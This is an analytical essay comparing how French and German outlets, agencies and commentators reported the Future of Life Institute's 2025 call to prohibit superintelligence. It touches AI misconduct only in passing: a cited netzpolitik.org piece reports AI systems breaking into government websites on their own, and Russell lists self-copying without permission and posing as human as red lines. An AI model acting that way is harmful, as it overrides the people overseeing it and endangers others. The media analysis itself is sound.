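# German and French press coverage of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

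## What the statement said and how to read reports of it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement is a one-sentence, thirty-word public appeal against building superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, as well as Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Newsrooms in many countries, including France and Germany, based their stories on the statement, the list of names and publicity material. Some stories focused on human extinction, others on Prince Harry.

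### The sentence and its gaps

The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, FLI grants that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then lists concerns about going further. People could become economically obsolete and lose power, freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. National security could suffer, and the last concern listed is "potential human extinction".

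The preamble also gives the statement's purpose, which is to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Much of what FLI wanted the public to learn was therefore who had signed.

The sentence gives no end date for the prohibition. FLI did not specify who should impose it, which body would decide when scientists agree and the public is supportive, or how to measure either condition. "Strong" support might mean 60% in an American poll or a vote in every affected country.

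The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published two and a half years earlier, in March 2023, was far more specific. Its signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and in a way that outsiders could verify. If the labs did not, governments should impose a moratorium. "More powerful" was less precise than it looked, so in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) the organisers suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. Still, anyone could have checked after six months whether the pause had happened. As CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* reported, no major AI company complied, and Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory,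 was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

The two demands also differ in what they would stop. The 2023 pause would have halted work that was under way or about to start, while the 2025 prohibition applies only to a kind of AI that nobody had yet built. The AI blogger thezvi concluded in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people who think superintelligence is many years off should expect a reasonable version of the prohibition to change very little in the meantime.

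Critics objected to the statement's lack of detail. In an exchange with its defenders recounted by thezvi, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that nobody would enjoy signing a version concrete enough to carry out, because stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global authority with enormous power. Ball objected most to the safety condition. He would have accepted an outright "never", but he could not see how the research needed to show that superintelligence is safe would continue under a prohibition. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are much easier to apply. Ball's argument is stronger as regards policy, because a law would have to settle what the statement leaves open. But FLI wanted a show of agreement, and Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national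 security adviser, would be unlikely to sign the same draft law.

Journalists have to tell readers what the signatories want done, by whom and for how long, but the statement is vague on these points.

### What FLI gave journalists

FLI's press contact, Chase Hardin, wrote a press release for the launch. FLI's website now dates it 27 March 2026, although the text announces the statement as that day's news. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) promotes an "unprecedented and politically diverse coalition" in its first sentence. The subheading lists Bengio and Hinton first, then Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, then Rice, Wozniak and the Virgin founder Richard Branson, followed by five unnamed Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and two actors.

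A reporter who opened with the unlikely mix of scientists, celebrities and political enemies may have been following the lead of the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, which was proud of that mix. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute's newsletter on the launch, asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same letter. CBS News interpreted the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's movement while the White House was loosening limits on AI.

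News editors gave Prince Harry more prominence than FLI did. In FLI's press release, Hardin left him out of the subheading and named him only in the body, after a retired admiral, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's AI adviser and the musician will.i.am. He was also not among the ten names that thezvi found at the top of the statement's website, where Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell came first. Yet Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names him first, as does Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025) in *Fortune*.

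Hardin added personal notes from signatories for reporters to quote. Prince Harry's note, which begins "The future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it", appears twice in the release, once without its last sentence, "There is no second chance." Russell wrote, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a request for adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. In the same release, Tegmark said that experts want to ban superintelligence. The signatories also disagreed about the goal. Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", whereas the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it completely unnecessary. Reporters could present the appeal as moderate or radical, depending on which signatories they quoted from the release.

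Hardin also reworded the demand in the release. There, the prohibition lasts until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable", whereas the statement requires agreement among scientists. The release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the statement's "essentially all". These slips are small but useful, because a journalist who repeats them was probably working from the release.

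The last item was a poll of 2,000 US adults, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned. It ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, and FLI put the results online a few days before the statement. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible", while 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. The finding closest to the statement is that 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either for good or until there is proof that people can control it and that it is safe.

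That 64% combines two opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported them separately: 30% said never, and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. (Transformer, a news site on AI politics, disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher.) Hardin's release attributes the milder view to the whole 64%. Tegmark says in the release that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which seems to count everyone except the 5% who chose full speed. If so, it includes roughly 31% who chose neither full speed nor a halt. The poll is evidence about Americans only, so a French or German article that cites it as what "the public" thinks overgeneralizes.

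### What the number of signatures gives away

Bloomberg's report is timestamped 4:01 UTC on 22 October, which was 00:01 in New York and 6:01 in Paris and Berlin. The timing suggests an embargo, under which journalists receive advance copies but agree not to publish before a set time. FLI had used one in 2023, when the letter leaked early and pranksters added false names. Reporters with advance material would have had the list of signatories as it stood before the public could sign, which probably explains why the first totals were so low.

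The reported signatory totals varied a good deal within about a day. *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), from the French news agency AFP, gave more than 700. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* took its figure of more than 800 from the *Financial Times*. The US broadcaster CNBC reported more than 850, and *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, from the German site The Decoder, gave more than 1,000. Gizmodo reported 1,300 and The Daily Beast 2,000. FLI itself was claiming more than 15,000 by 6:10 p.m. on 22 October, according to a post in its newsletter.

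The figure of 850 appears in CNBC's text, which the Jordanian site Ammon News reprinted as *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. *Over 850 global leaders urge ban on 'AI Superintelligence’* (2025), published the same day by the Indian site Storyboard18, credits CNBC but changes its 850 people, "including tech leaders", to 850 "global tech leaders". A day later, TechCentral.ie's *Experts call for a halt to the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) still gave the number as more than 850. The statement's website should have shown a total many times larger that morning, so the Irish writer was very likely working from an earlier text.

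Signatures accumulate, so the count in an article shows the earliest time it could have been taken from the statement's site. A low count in a late article suggests that the number was copied from an earlier source, but does not prove it. "More than 700" is also true of 850, and an editor may have counted only prominent signatories. A shared number is a reason to look for a credit line or shared wording.

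The later totals span weeks rather than hours. thezvi recorded 32,214, and the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, gave a figure of over 50,000. The newsletter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave "over 65,000" in its title and "almost 65,000" in its text. The statement's website at one point showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest figure, 134,015, appears on FLI's website. FLI filters out spam and duplicates and checks e-mail addresses, but it confirms only some signatures through direct contact or a public declaration. An article that refers to 130,000 "experts" misdescribes the list.

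### Five questions for an article

A report's frame is the choice of what to include and emphasize, which suggests to readers what the story is about. Every report has a frame because none can include everything, and a frame can mislead even when every sentence is true. Readers can check the frame in the article itself, unlike the journalist's motives. Five questions help identify the frame of an article about the statement.

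1. **Who is in the headline and the first sentence?** Scientists suggest a warning from people who know the technology. A prince suggests a celebrity story, and Bannon beside Rice a political curiosity. Scientists first, or the political mixture, matches FLI's own order. Harry first does not.

2. **Which verb states the demand?** "Ban" is close to the text, and FLI uses it too, whatever Russell says. "Stop" or "halt" is fair if the two conditions follow soon after. "Pause" brings back 2023 and suggests a short break, and "slow down" is wrong, because the signatories do not ask for slower work on superintelligence but for none. CNBC managed both "an end" and "a pause" in its first two sentences. Nolan's headline has the signatories calling on AI labs to halt, which supplies an addressee that the 2025 sentence lacks and the 2023 letter had.

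3. **Which risks does the reporter name?** Extinction alone makes the statement more apocalyptic than its preamble, and jobs alone make it tamer. Propaganda and untruth are a giveaway: they figure in the 2023 letter and nowhere in the 2025 text, so a reporter who lists disinformation got it from somewhere else.

4. **Does the reporter quote a doubter?** Hardin's release contains none, so an objection is a sign of independent work, by the newsroom or by whichever agency it relied on. Doubters were not hard to find. Besides Ball there was Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter. Doubt can also come without a named critic, as in the passage where CBS News noted that AI companies sometimes inflate what their products can do.

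5. **What comes from an agency?** News agencies such as AFP, the German dpa and the American AP send texts to subscribing outlets, which may print them unchanged, cut them or build on them. A credit line settles the matter where there is one. Otherwise shared mistakes are better evidence than shared facts, because two reporters can each copy a correct detail from the press release but seldom make the same error separately. AFP, for instance, printed Hardin's reworded version of the demand as a quotation from the open letter itself, and any other article with that misattribution probably descends from the agency's text.

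## French coverage and the Agence France-Presse report

On 22 October 2025, Agence France-Presse (AFP) sent subscribers a report from Paris on the statement. The English version has eleven paragraphs and fewer than 400 words. The only other evidence from France is a law firm's commentary and one entry in a monthly digest on a volunteer-run technology site. None of these three texts is an article by a French newspaper or broadcaster, so they do not show whether or how Le Monde, Le Figaro, Libération or franceinfo covered the story. AFP also serves its French subscribers in French, so the English wording is only a rough guide to what they received.

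### The AFP report

AFP's headline was "Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest". Celebrities come first, and "AI giants" is an odd name for Hinton and his colleagues, since journalists generally use it for companies such as OpenAI and Google. Someone who read only the headline could have thought that the companies building AI wanted to stop. Further down, AFP reported that most major developers are striving for human-level AI or even superintelligence.

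AFP reported in its first sentence that more than 700 "scientists, political figures and celebrities" were calling for an end to the development of AI "capable of outsmarting humans". It named three of them in that sentence, Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, none of whom is a scientist. The word "end" is too strong, because the signatories would allow the development to go ahead on two conditions.

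Those conditions appear in the second paragraph, in the press release sentence that AFP misattributed to the open letter. That sentence omits the requirements that scientific agreement be broad and public support strong, which makes the demand milder than it was, after AFP's previous sentence had made it harsher.

AFP also cut the quotation short. In Hardin's release, the sentence goes on to say that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in, according to a new poll. AFP made a similar cut near the end, when it quoted Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder and executive director. It introduced his words with "added on Wednesday", as if he were speaking in a conversation, but they match the release word for word. AFP left out the next part of his statement, which says that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether this is OK: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

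Both cuts removed the poll, which AFP mentioned nowhere else. An editor could have had good reasons to drop it, since FLI had commissioned it and Aguirre was presenting the views of 2,000 American adults as those of humanity. But AFP kept his claim that AI companies are "wildly out of step with what the public wants", now without any supporting evidence. Readers in Paris or Jakarta would naturally have taken "the public" to include them.

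The AFP report emphasizes celebrities only in its headline and first sentence. The scientists appear in the third paragraph: Hinton with his Nobel Prize, Russell with his Berkeley professorship and Bengio as the world's most-cited AI scientist, a description Hardin had also used. AFP quoted none of them and gave Bengio a single clause, although he teaches at a French-language university in Montreal and would have been a natural person for a French agency to interview. Branson, Wozniak, Bannon and Rice come next. AFP put Bannon and Rice side by side and identified each by the president they had served, so even readers who knew neither could see that political opponents had signed. Prince Harry reappears only in the fifth paragraph, with his wife Meghan, will.i.am and the Vatican's AI expert, Paolo Benanti.

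AFP did add some reporting of its own. At a September event held by the German media group Axel Springer, it recalled, OpenAI head Sam Altman had said that superintelligence could arrive within five years. The forecast makes the appeal look urgent, and AFP gave no other estimate. Yet in March the agency had published *Startups and academics clash*, in which Barfield (2025) reported on the dispute over whether superhuman AI was really "coming into view", as Altman had put it. With a sentence about that dispute, AFP could have told its October readers that the five-year figure was contested.

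AFP also spoke to Tegmark, who said that companies should not aim for superintelligence without any regulatory framework. This is surprisingly mild, since such a framework could still allow companies to pursue superintelligence, and in the press release Tegmark said that experts want to ban it. Because AFP paraphrased him, readers cannot tell whether he or the agency softened the point.

The last paragraph links the statement to an appeal that AI researchers and workers had published a month earlier, during the United Nations General Assembly, urging governments to agree on "red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. This was useful context because the appeal, unlike the statement, had an addressee and a deadline. AFP did not mention the 2023 pause letter, in which the same organisers had made a more modest request that the companies ignored.

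The largest omission is the risks. AFP described FLI as a group that campaigns "against the dangers of AI" but never said what the dangers were. It did not mention extinction, lost jobs, lost freedoms or national security, so readers would have learned that many famous people wanted to stop something but had little idea why.

The AFP report also includes no critic of the statement. Apart from Altman, AFP quoted or paraphrased only people who run FLI. The obvious French critic to include was Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

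### How subscribers changed it

Two newspapers outside Europe changed the framing of AFP's report without doing any reporting of their own. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) has the same eleven paragraphs as AFP's original. Its headline replaces the celebrities with experts and politicians, so the article looks like a policy story until the first sentence, which names Prince Harry first.

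The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah instead gave Prince Harry and Meghan more prominence than AFP did. Its version, *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* (2025), names the couple in the headline and includes a photograph of them at a gala. An editor also added Meghan and Hinton to the names in the first sentence, so a scientist appears earlier than in AFP's text.

Both papers credited AFP and repeated the press release's sentence as a quotation from the open letter. The Jakarta Post also used it as the summary under its headline. A French newspaper that subscribed to AFP could have made any of these changes, so it is better not to guess at its article from the agency's text, or at the agency's text from a headline.

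### The same story from the Associated Press

Matt O'Brien's report on the launch for the Associated Press (AP), which *Fortune* ran the same day, also opened with celebrities, so AFP's opening does not show that European newsrooms were especially taken with them. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) began with Prince Harry and Meghan joining Bannon, Glenn Beck, and unnamed "prominent computer scientists" and others. It named no scientist until after the text of the statement, a note from Prince Harry and a line about Meghan, whereas AFP named Hinton, Russell and Bengio much sooner.

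Other American newsrooms made similar choices. Bloomberg named Hinton in its first sentence, but after Prince Harry, Meghan and Bannon. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) names Prince Harry, will.i.am and Bannon first and includes pictures of all three. It also describes the demand more broadly, as a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. These few articles don't establish a national pattern, but they show that European outlets were not alone in leading with Prince Harry.

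The two agency reports differ much more after the opening. O'Brien's AP report included the full thirty-word statement and quoted the preamble's list of concerns, from economic obsolescence to extinction, so AP's subscribers had the exact conditions and the reasons for them. AFP's subscribers had neither. O'Brien made one mistake early on, describing superintelligence as AI meant to surpass humans at "many tasks", but the quotation from the preamble a few lines later corrects it.

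O'Brien also asked Tegmark whether he had approached Elon Musk again. Tegmark said he had written to the heads of all the major US developers but had not expected them to sign. He felt some sympathy for them because competition gave them an "irresistible pressure to keep going". He thought the answer was to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". This plan is much more definite than the "regulatory framework" in AFP's paraphrase, and it identifies who would impose the prohibition, which the statement does not.

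Neither agency quoted an opponent, but O'Brien raised a doubt himself. He pointed out that companies pursuing superintelligence sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which helps sales and feeds worries about an AI bubble. His example was an OpenAI researcher's claim that ChatGPT had figured out unsolved mathematics problems, when it had found answers already online. Tegmark agreed that a lot was overhyped but said AI had still advanced faster in four years than most people had predicted.

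CBS News made the same points about inflated products, Musk's new company and the attempt to reach Trump's movement. They almost certainly came from O'Brien's text, so the scepticism at both newsrooms probably came from one reporter.

As with AFP's report, editors chose their own headlines. In *Fortune*'s headline, the signatories demand a ban before superintelligence "destroys the world", a phrase that O'Brien did not use. Broadband Breakfast ran the same opening under a milder headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI*.

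### Euronews and the "slowdown"

Euronews reports for a pan-European audience, so its article should not count as French coverage, but it is a useful comparison because Pascale Davies presented the signatories very differently from both agencies. In *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown*, she named Hinton and Bengio first, followed by Wozniak and Branson. Bannon appears in the last sentence, as a "media personality" alongside the actor Stephen Fry. The article mentions neither Prince Harry nor Rice. Readers learn that scientists and businesspeople are worried, but not that former advisers to Trump and Obama both signed the statement.

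Davies handled the demand less well. The headline and first sentence describe the signatories as calling for a "slowdown" in the race to superintelligence, which is incompatible with the statement's "prohibition" and its two conditions, all of which Davies quoted accurately further down. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would have thought the signatories were demanding a slowdown, which they were not. FLI had tried to prevent this misunderstanding in its press release, where Hardin wrote that the signatories were calling for secure innovation "rather than slowing down AI development".

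On the risks, Davies was more thorough than AFP and quoted the preamble's full list. The article contains no critic of the statement, but it does contain some doubt about the industry. Davies wrote that Meta and other companies use "superintelligence" as a buzzword to hype their models, and noted that world leaders regard winning the AI race as vital to national security. Davies also set old warnings from two AI executives against their absence from the list. Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Mustafa Suleyman had said that people should not invent it until they could prove it safe, which is close to the statement's first condition. Neither had signed. (Davies called Suleyman the chief executive of Microsoft, but he ran only its AI division.)

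Nothing in the article suggests that it drew on AFP's report. Davies took the demand from the statement and did not repeat the quotation AFP had misattributed. He reported more than 850 signatories, while AFP reported more than 700.

### The demand in French

A French version of the demand appeared two weeks after the launch on LinuxFr.org, a site whose users write and edit the articles. *Nouvelles sur l’IA de octobre 2025* (Moonz, 2025), a long round-up of the month's AI news, gave the statement one paragraph. Moonz acknowledges that the digest involves almost no original research and summarises the weekly posts of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), which Moonz describes as already a secondary source. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated the quotations, and Moonz advises anyone who can to read the English instead.

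| The statement | The French version | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "a prohibition" | "une interdiction" | a ban or prohibition |
| "consensus that it will be done safely" | "consensus scientifique établissant que cela peut être fait de manière sûre" | scientific consensus establishing that it can be done safely |
| "strong public buy-in" | "une forte adhésion du public" | strong public support |

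"Interdiction" is a good choice because it is the ordinary French word for a legal or official ban, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a pause. "Adhésion" is reasonable too, although it suggests active support, whereas people can "buy in" to a plan by just going along with it.

The French wording in the middle row changes the meaning. For the prohibition to end, the English requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the French requires them to agree only that it *can* be. Researchers might one day accept that a safe method exists but doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. The prohibition would then stay in place under the English condition but could end under the French one.

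Moonz named no signatories, saying only that they came from universities, industry, politics and "even" the religious world. Moonz mentioned no risks or critics in the paragraph, but linked to two of Mowshowitz's posts about the statement. It is the only one of these accounts that doesn't mention a celebrity.

### A French lawyer's reading

The law firm DDG published a commentary by Vincent Fauchoux two days after the launch. It is legal opinion and should not be judged as reporting, but Fauchoux discussed what a "prohibition" would be in law and who would decide when to lift it, which AFP did not cover.

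In DDG's *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025)* (2025), Fauchoux argued that the word "prohibition" implies a binding legal ban and goes beyond an ethical recommendation. He wrote that states would need to adopt a national or international legal instrument based on precaution and collective security. He observed that the statement does not say who would assess its two conditions, safety and public approval, or how. He proposed that an independent scientific body verify safety, that the public give its approval through a consultation or a mandate from legislators, and that authorities monitor access to the computing power needed to train the most powerful models.

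Fauchoux's proposals are sensible, but they are his own, and many signatories might reject them. This supports Dean Ball's complaint that a workable version of the statement would be much harder to sign. Fauchoux did not say how an international ban would bind a country that refused to join, which Ball expected would require a powerful global authority.

Fauchoux then compared the demand with the European Union's AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties such as transparency and risk management on the makers of general-purpose models. It contains no general ban on developing very capable AI, so the signatories are asking for much more than European law provides. Neither AFP nor Davies made this point, though it is relevant to French readers.

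Fauchoux's comparison with existing controls on nuclear research, biotechnology and chemical weapons is less convincing. He wrote that in those fields scientific progress remains legitimate and only its application is subject to collective oversight. But the statement would prohibit the development of superintelligence itself. He also included "large-scale social manipulation" among the risks identified in the statement, although the preamble does not mention it.

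## German coverage

The evidence from Germany consists of one news report, one newspaper interview and one political essay. The news report, by the AI site The Decoder, is in English. The business daily Handelsblatt asked Stuart Russell about the statement three months after the launch, and the essayist Axel Fersen discussed it a year after the launch. These texts don't show whether or how the news agency dpa, the Tagesschau, Der Spiegel or the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung covered the launch. German-language journalists also wrote about the 2023 pause letter and about the motives of people who warn of superintelligence.

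### The Decoder

The Decoder ran the headline "The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence", which names no signatories and identifies the organiser by its old campaign. The comparison with that campaign is partly fair, since Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari signed both texts. But it makes the statement sound like a repeat, and "warning" is too weak for a demand. The article's first sentence corrects this by saying that more than 1,000 experts and public figures are calling for a "ban", followed by both conditions in the statement's own words.

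The article then lists economic upheaval, loss of human control, threats to civil liberties and possible extinction, which covers most of the preamble but leaves out national security. It names Hinton and Bengio first, then Russell. It later names Wozniak, Branson, Rice, Prince Harry and Meghan to show that support "stretches well beyond academia". The line introducing Prince Harry's quotation begins "Even Prince Harry has something to say about AI", which sounds faintly amused.

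Bannon is not mentioned, although AFP had named him next to Rice in the report that SpaceDaily carried, and FLI had advertised that kind of pairing. Without him, Rice is just another well-known name, and a reader could take the signatories for the usual mix of scientists, businesspeople and liberals.

The Decoder also shortened Russell's remark, reporting that "this time" the group was not calling for a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but only for adequate safety measures. Russell had written this as a personal note, not as the group's position, and it is hard to reconcile with the article's first sentence, which is about a ban. The Decoder left out the end of the remark, which CBS News printed, so its readers saw extinction on the list of risks but did not learn that Russell was citing the developers' own view.

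The Decoder reported that the 2023 letter made headlines and started a debate but had no effect on the industry's pace. This was useful context that AFP lacked. However, The Decoder was too broad in describing the letter's demand as a pause on "advanced AI research", because the letter concerned only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The Decoder included criticism from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, but it was not about the statement. LeCun had recently called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it. That charge does not apply to Hinton or Russell, who do not run AI companies. The article ends by discussing a possible investment bubble, which worries Russell and others.

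The Decoder credited no news agency and did not repeat the quotation that AFP misattributed. The signatories' remarks look like the personal notes that FLI had collected for reporters, so The Decoder probably based the article on FLI's material and added the section on LeCun and the bubble itself.

### Russell in Handelsblatt

Handelsblatt (2026) published Luisa Bomke's two-page interview with Russell on 29 January. The headline was about getting rid of the CEO, because Russell expects shareholders to eventually replace chief executives with AI. The statement came up in one question, when Bomke asked whether the risk of extinction was why he and others had written a letter in December demanding a stop to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans in every respect.

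She almost certainly meant the statement, since Russell replied by citing its two conditions. But the statement came out in October and concerns superintelligence. Handelsblatt's readers would have thought the signatories wanted to stop something less advanced.

Russell did not correct either point. He agreed that extinction was the reason, and said that without control over more powerful systems, humans would have no more say over their existence than chimpanzees have now. He then said the letter was "nicht als Verbotsforderung gemeint" (not meant as a demand for a ban). He said AGI should not exist until it was clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinced scientists and that the public broadly accepted.

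The statement still calls for a ban, with conditions for lifting it. Russell seems to be distinguishing between outlawing a technology for good and making its developers prove that it is safe. Earlier in the interview, he said that nobody calls a person who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding a sceptic of nuclear power. The distinction is reasonable, but the statement does contain the word "prohibition". Handelsblatt repeated Russell's gentler description in a large pull quote.

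He was franker about the safety condition than FLI had been. He said an aircraft is safe if it stays off the ground until someone wants to land it, but general AI systems have so many uses that nobody can list all the ways they might do harm. He therefore suggested "behavioral red lines", things an AI must never do, such as copy itself without permission, pose as a human or advise terrorists on biological weapons. These are much easier to write into a law than the statement's conditions.

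The interview also included the extinction argument that The Decoder had cut. Russell said AI companies themselves put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50%. When Bomke questioned the top figure, Russell cited Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and had guessed between 5 and 50%, a range too wide to show much more than that Shear was worried.

Bomke asked whether Europe, which depends on American and Chinese models, needed powerful models of its own to be politically independent. Russell replied that this depended on whether people thought they had to build a technology that could wipe them out. He said that many of the promised benefits did not require AGI, and gave the example of the specialised protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize.

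### The demand in German

*Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("Confusing warning with advertising"; Fersen, 2026) contains the closest German paraphrase of the statement. Fersen wrote the essay for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a circle named after a Social Democratic politician. The table shows his wording beside Russell's from the interview.

| The statement | The essay | The interview |
|---|---|---|
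| "a prohibition" | "Verbot" (ban) | "nicht als Verbotsforderung gemeint" (not meant as a demand for a ban) |
| "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | "ein breiter wissenschaftlicher Konsens über Sicherheit und Beherrschbarkeit" (a broad scientific consensus on safety and controllability) | "wenn klar ist, wie man sie sicher macht" (once it is clear how to make it safe) |
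| "strong public buy-in" | "die Öffentlichkeit zustimmt" (the public agrees) | "von der Öffentlichkeit breit akzeptiert" (broadly accepted by the public) |

"Verbot" is the ordinary German word for a ban and is as accurate as the French "interdiction". Fersen dropped "strong" from the last condition, so a bare majority might satisfy his version. Russell's wording in the middle row covers only whether superintelligence can be made safe, which is the same flaw as in the French translation on LinuxFr.org. Russell probably spoke English, so the translation may explain some of the difference.

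### How German newsrooms reported the 2023 letter

Headlines about the 2025 statement gave Prince Harry much the same prominence that the FAZ had given Elon Musk in its report on the 2023 pause letter, *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen* ("Open letter from tech giants"). The report's headline attributes the letter to a "Gruppe um Elon Musk" (a group around Elon Musk), though Musk was its most famous signatory, not its organiser. The first sentence mentions unnamed "well-known" AI researchers before Musk and Wozniak. Russell and Bengio appear two paragraphs later, after a co-founder of Pinterest. The report survives in a copy for students at the University of Trieste.

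The FAZ's report was thorough, though its headline used "Stoppt" (stop) where the text had the more accurate "unterbrechen" (interrupt). The FAZ translated the demand in full, including the fallback of a government moratorium. It quoted the letter's questions about propaganda, jobs and loss of control, and explained what a black-box model is. It added a German angle by mentioning the Heidelberg start-up Aleph Alpha, which was building similar systems. The report cited no critics and credited no news agency.

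All About Industries, a trade site from the Würzburg publisher Vogel, asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was being created. It then also named Musk first.

The regional daily Nürnberger Nachrichten reported the views of two experts from the area on the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt. Peter Dabrock, a theologian in Erlangen and former head of Germany's ethics council, thought the signatories were far too shrewd to believe that every programmer would stop work for six months. Ute Schmid, an AI researcher in Bamberg, agreed that a halt was unworkable, but she had signed because she wanted researchers, companies and politicians to discuss what society expects from AI in work, education, journalism and medicine. Her reason suggests that some people who signed in 2023 or 2025 may not have supported the literal demand.

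*Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, published in Umbau at Karlsruhe's University of Arts and Design, is harsher. It attacks the 2023 pause letter for spreading a "drastic doomsday mood" while the planet has other crises to deal with. "Criti-hype" is criticism that takes a seller's boasts at face value and so helps to spread them. The suspicion that such warnings help to sell AI was easier to sustain in 2023, when the letter's best-known signatory was about to sell AI himself.

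### Warnings as marketing

Fersen argues that large parts of the German public now regard talk of superintelligence as a Silicon Valley sales brochure, but he quotes only two articles as evidence, which cannot establish what the public thinks. A June 2023 commentary on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org called AI hype the best marketing that tech companies could wish for. In a 2026 article that t3n published from the German edition of MIT Technology Review, two AI critics ask whether real progress or "schlichtes Marketing" (plain marketing) lies behind announced breakthroughs. Both passages are also about boasts, and a person can believe that companies exaggerate and still fear what they are trying to build. Russell holds both views. He told Handelsblatt that he saw a 75% chance of the AI bubble bursting, and that the other 25%, in which the breakthroughs arrive, would in a sense be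 worse.

Fersen could have found better examples in autumn 2026, when AI executives were themselves talking about extinction. Schmollack (2026) told them to calm down in the left-leaning daily taz (*Panikmache der KI-Firmen*), and suspected a marketing strategy more than a real danger. Halm accused them in the trade publication iBusiness (*Die Bullshit-Apokalypse*) of having nothing to show and trying to bluff their way out of their commitments. Three days after Fersen's essay appeared, Adami (2026) wrote in the Luxembourg weekly woxx (*Sogenannte „künstliche Intelligenz“*) that the talk of extinction was an advertising campaign but also the companies' real ideology.

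These accusations do not fit together very well, because executives who warn in order to sell the product need investors to believe in it, not an excuse for breaking their promise to deliver it.

The view that these warnings work as marketing is more persuasive when it doesn't assume anyone is lying, because a company that calls its product a possible threat to civilisation is also calling it immensely powerful, whatever its motives. In *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, published on netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) began with AI systems breaking into government websites on their own, and did not treat the danger as invented. He complained that the industry had warned for years and changed little, partly because it set the terms of the debate.

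*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the Berlin-based organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that theories about the distant risks of AI attract powerful supporters and outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. It also objects that people who predict superintelligence treat technological progress as inevitable. Others doubt that AI is intelligent at all. In *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview in the Austrian magazine Profil, Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business said that AI always drives with its eyes on the rear-view mirror, while humans can sense what will matter next.

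On this view, the statement is convenient for AI companies because it would ban a product none of them has yet and leave their existing products alone.

Fersen's main reply is that companies advertise superintelligence and fight the warnings about it. Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone in July 2025. A month later, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set up a $100 million campaign network for AI-friendly candidates. If warnings raised share prices, Fersen argues, the industry would encourage them. This rebuts the crude version of the marketing view but not Rudl's, because executives may well like warnings that make their products seem powerful and still dislike laws that limit them.

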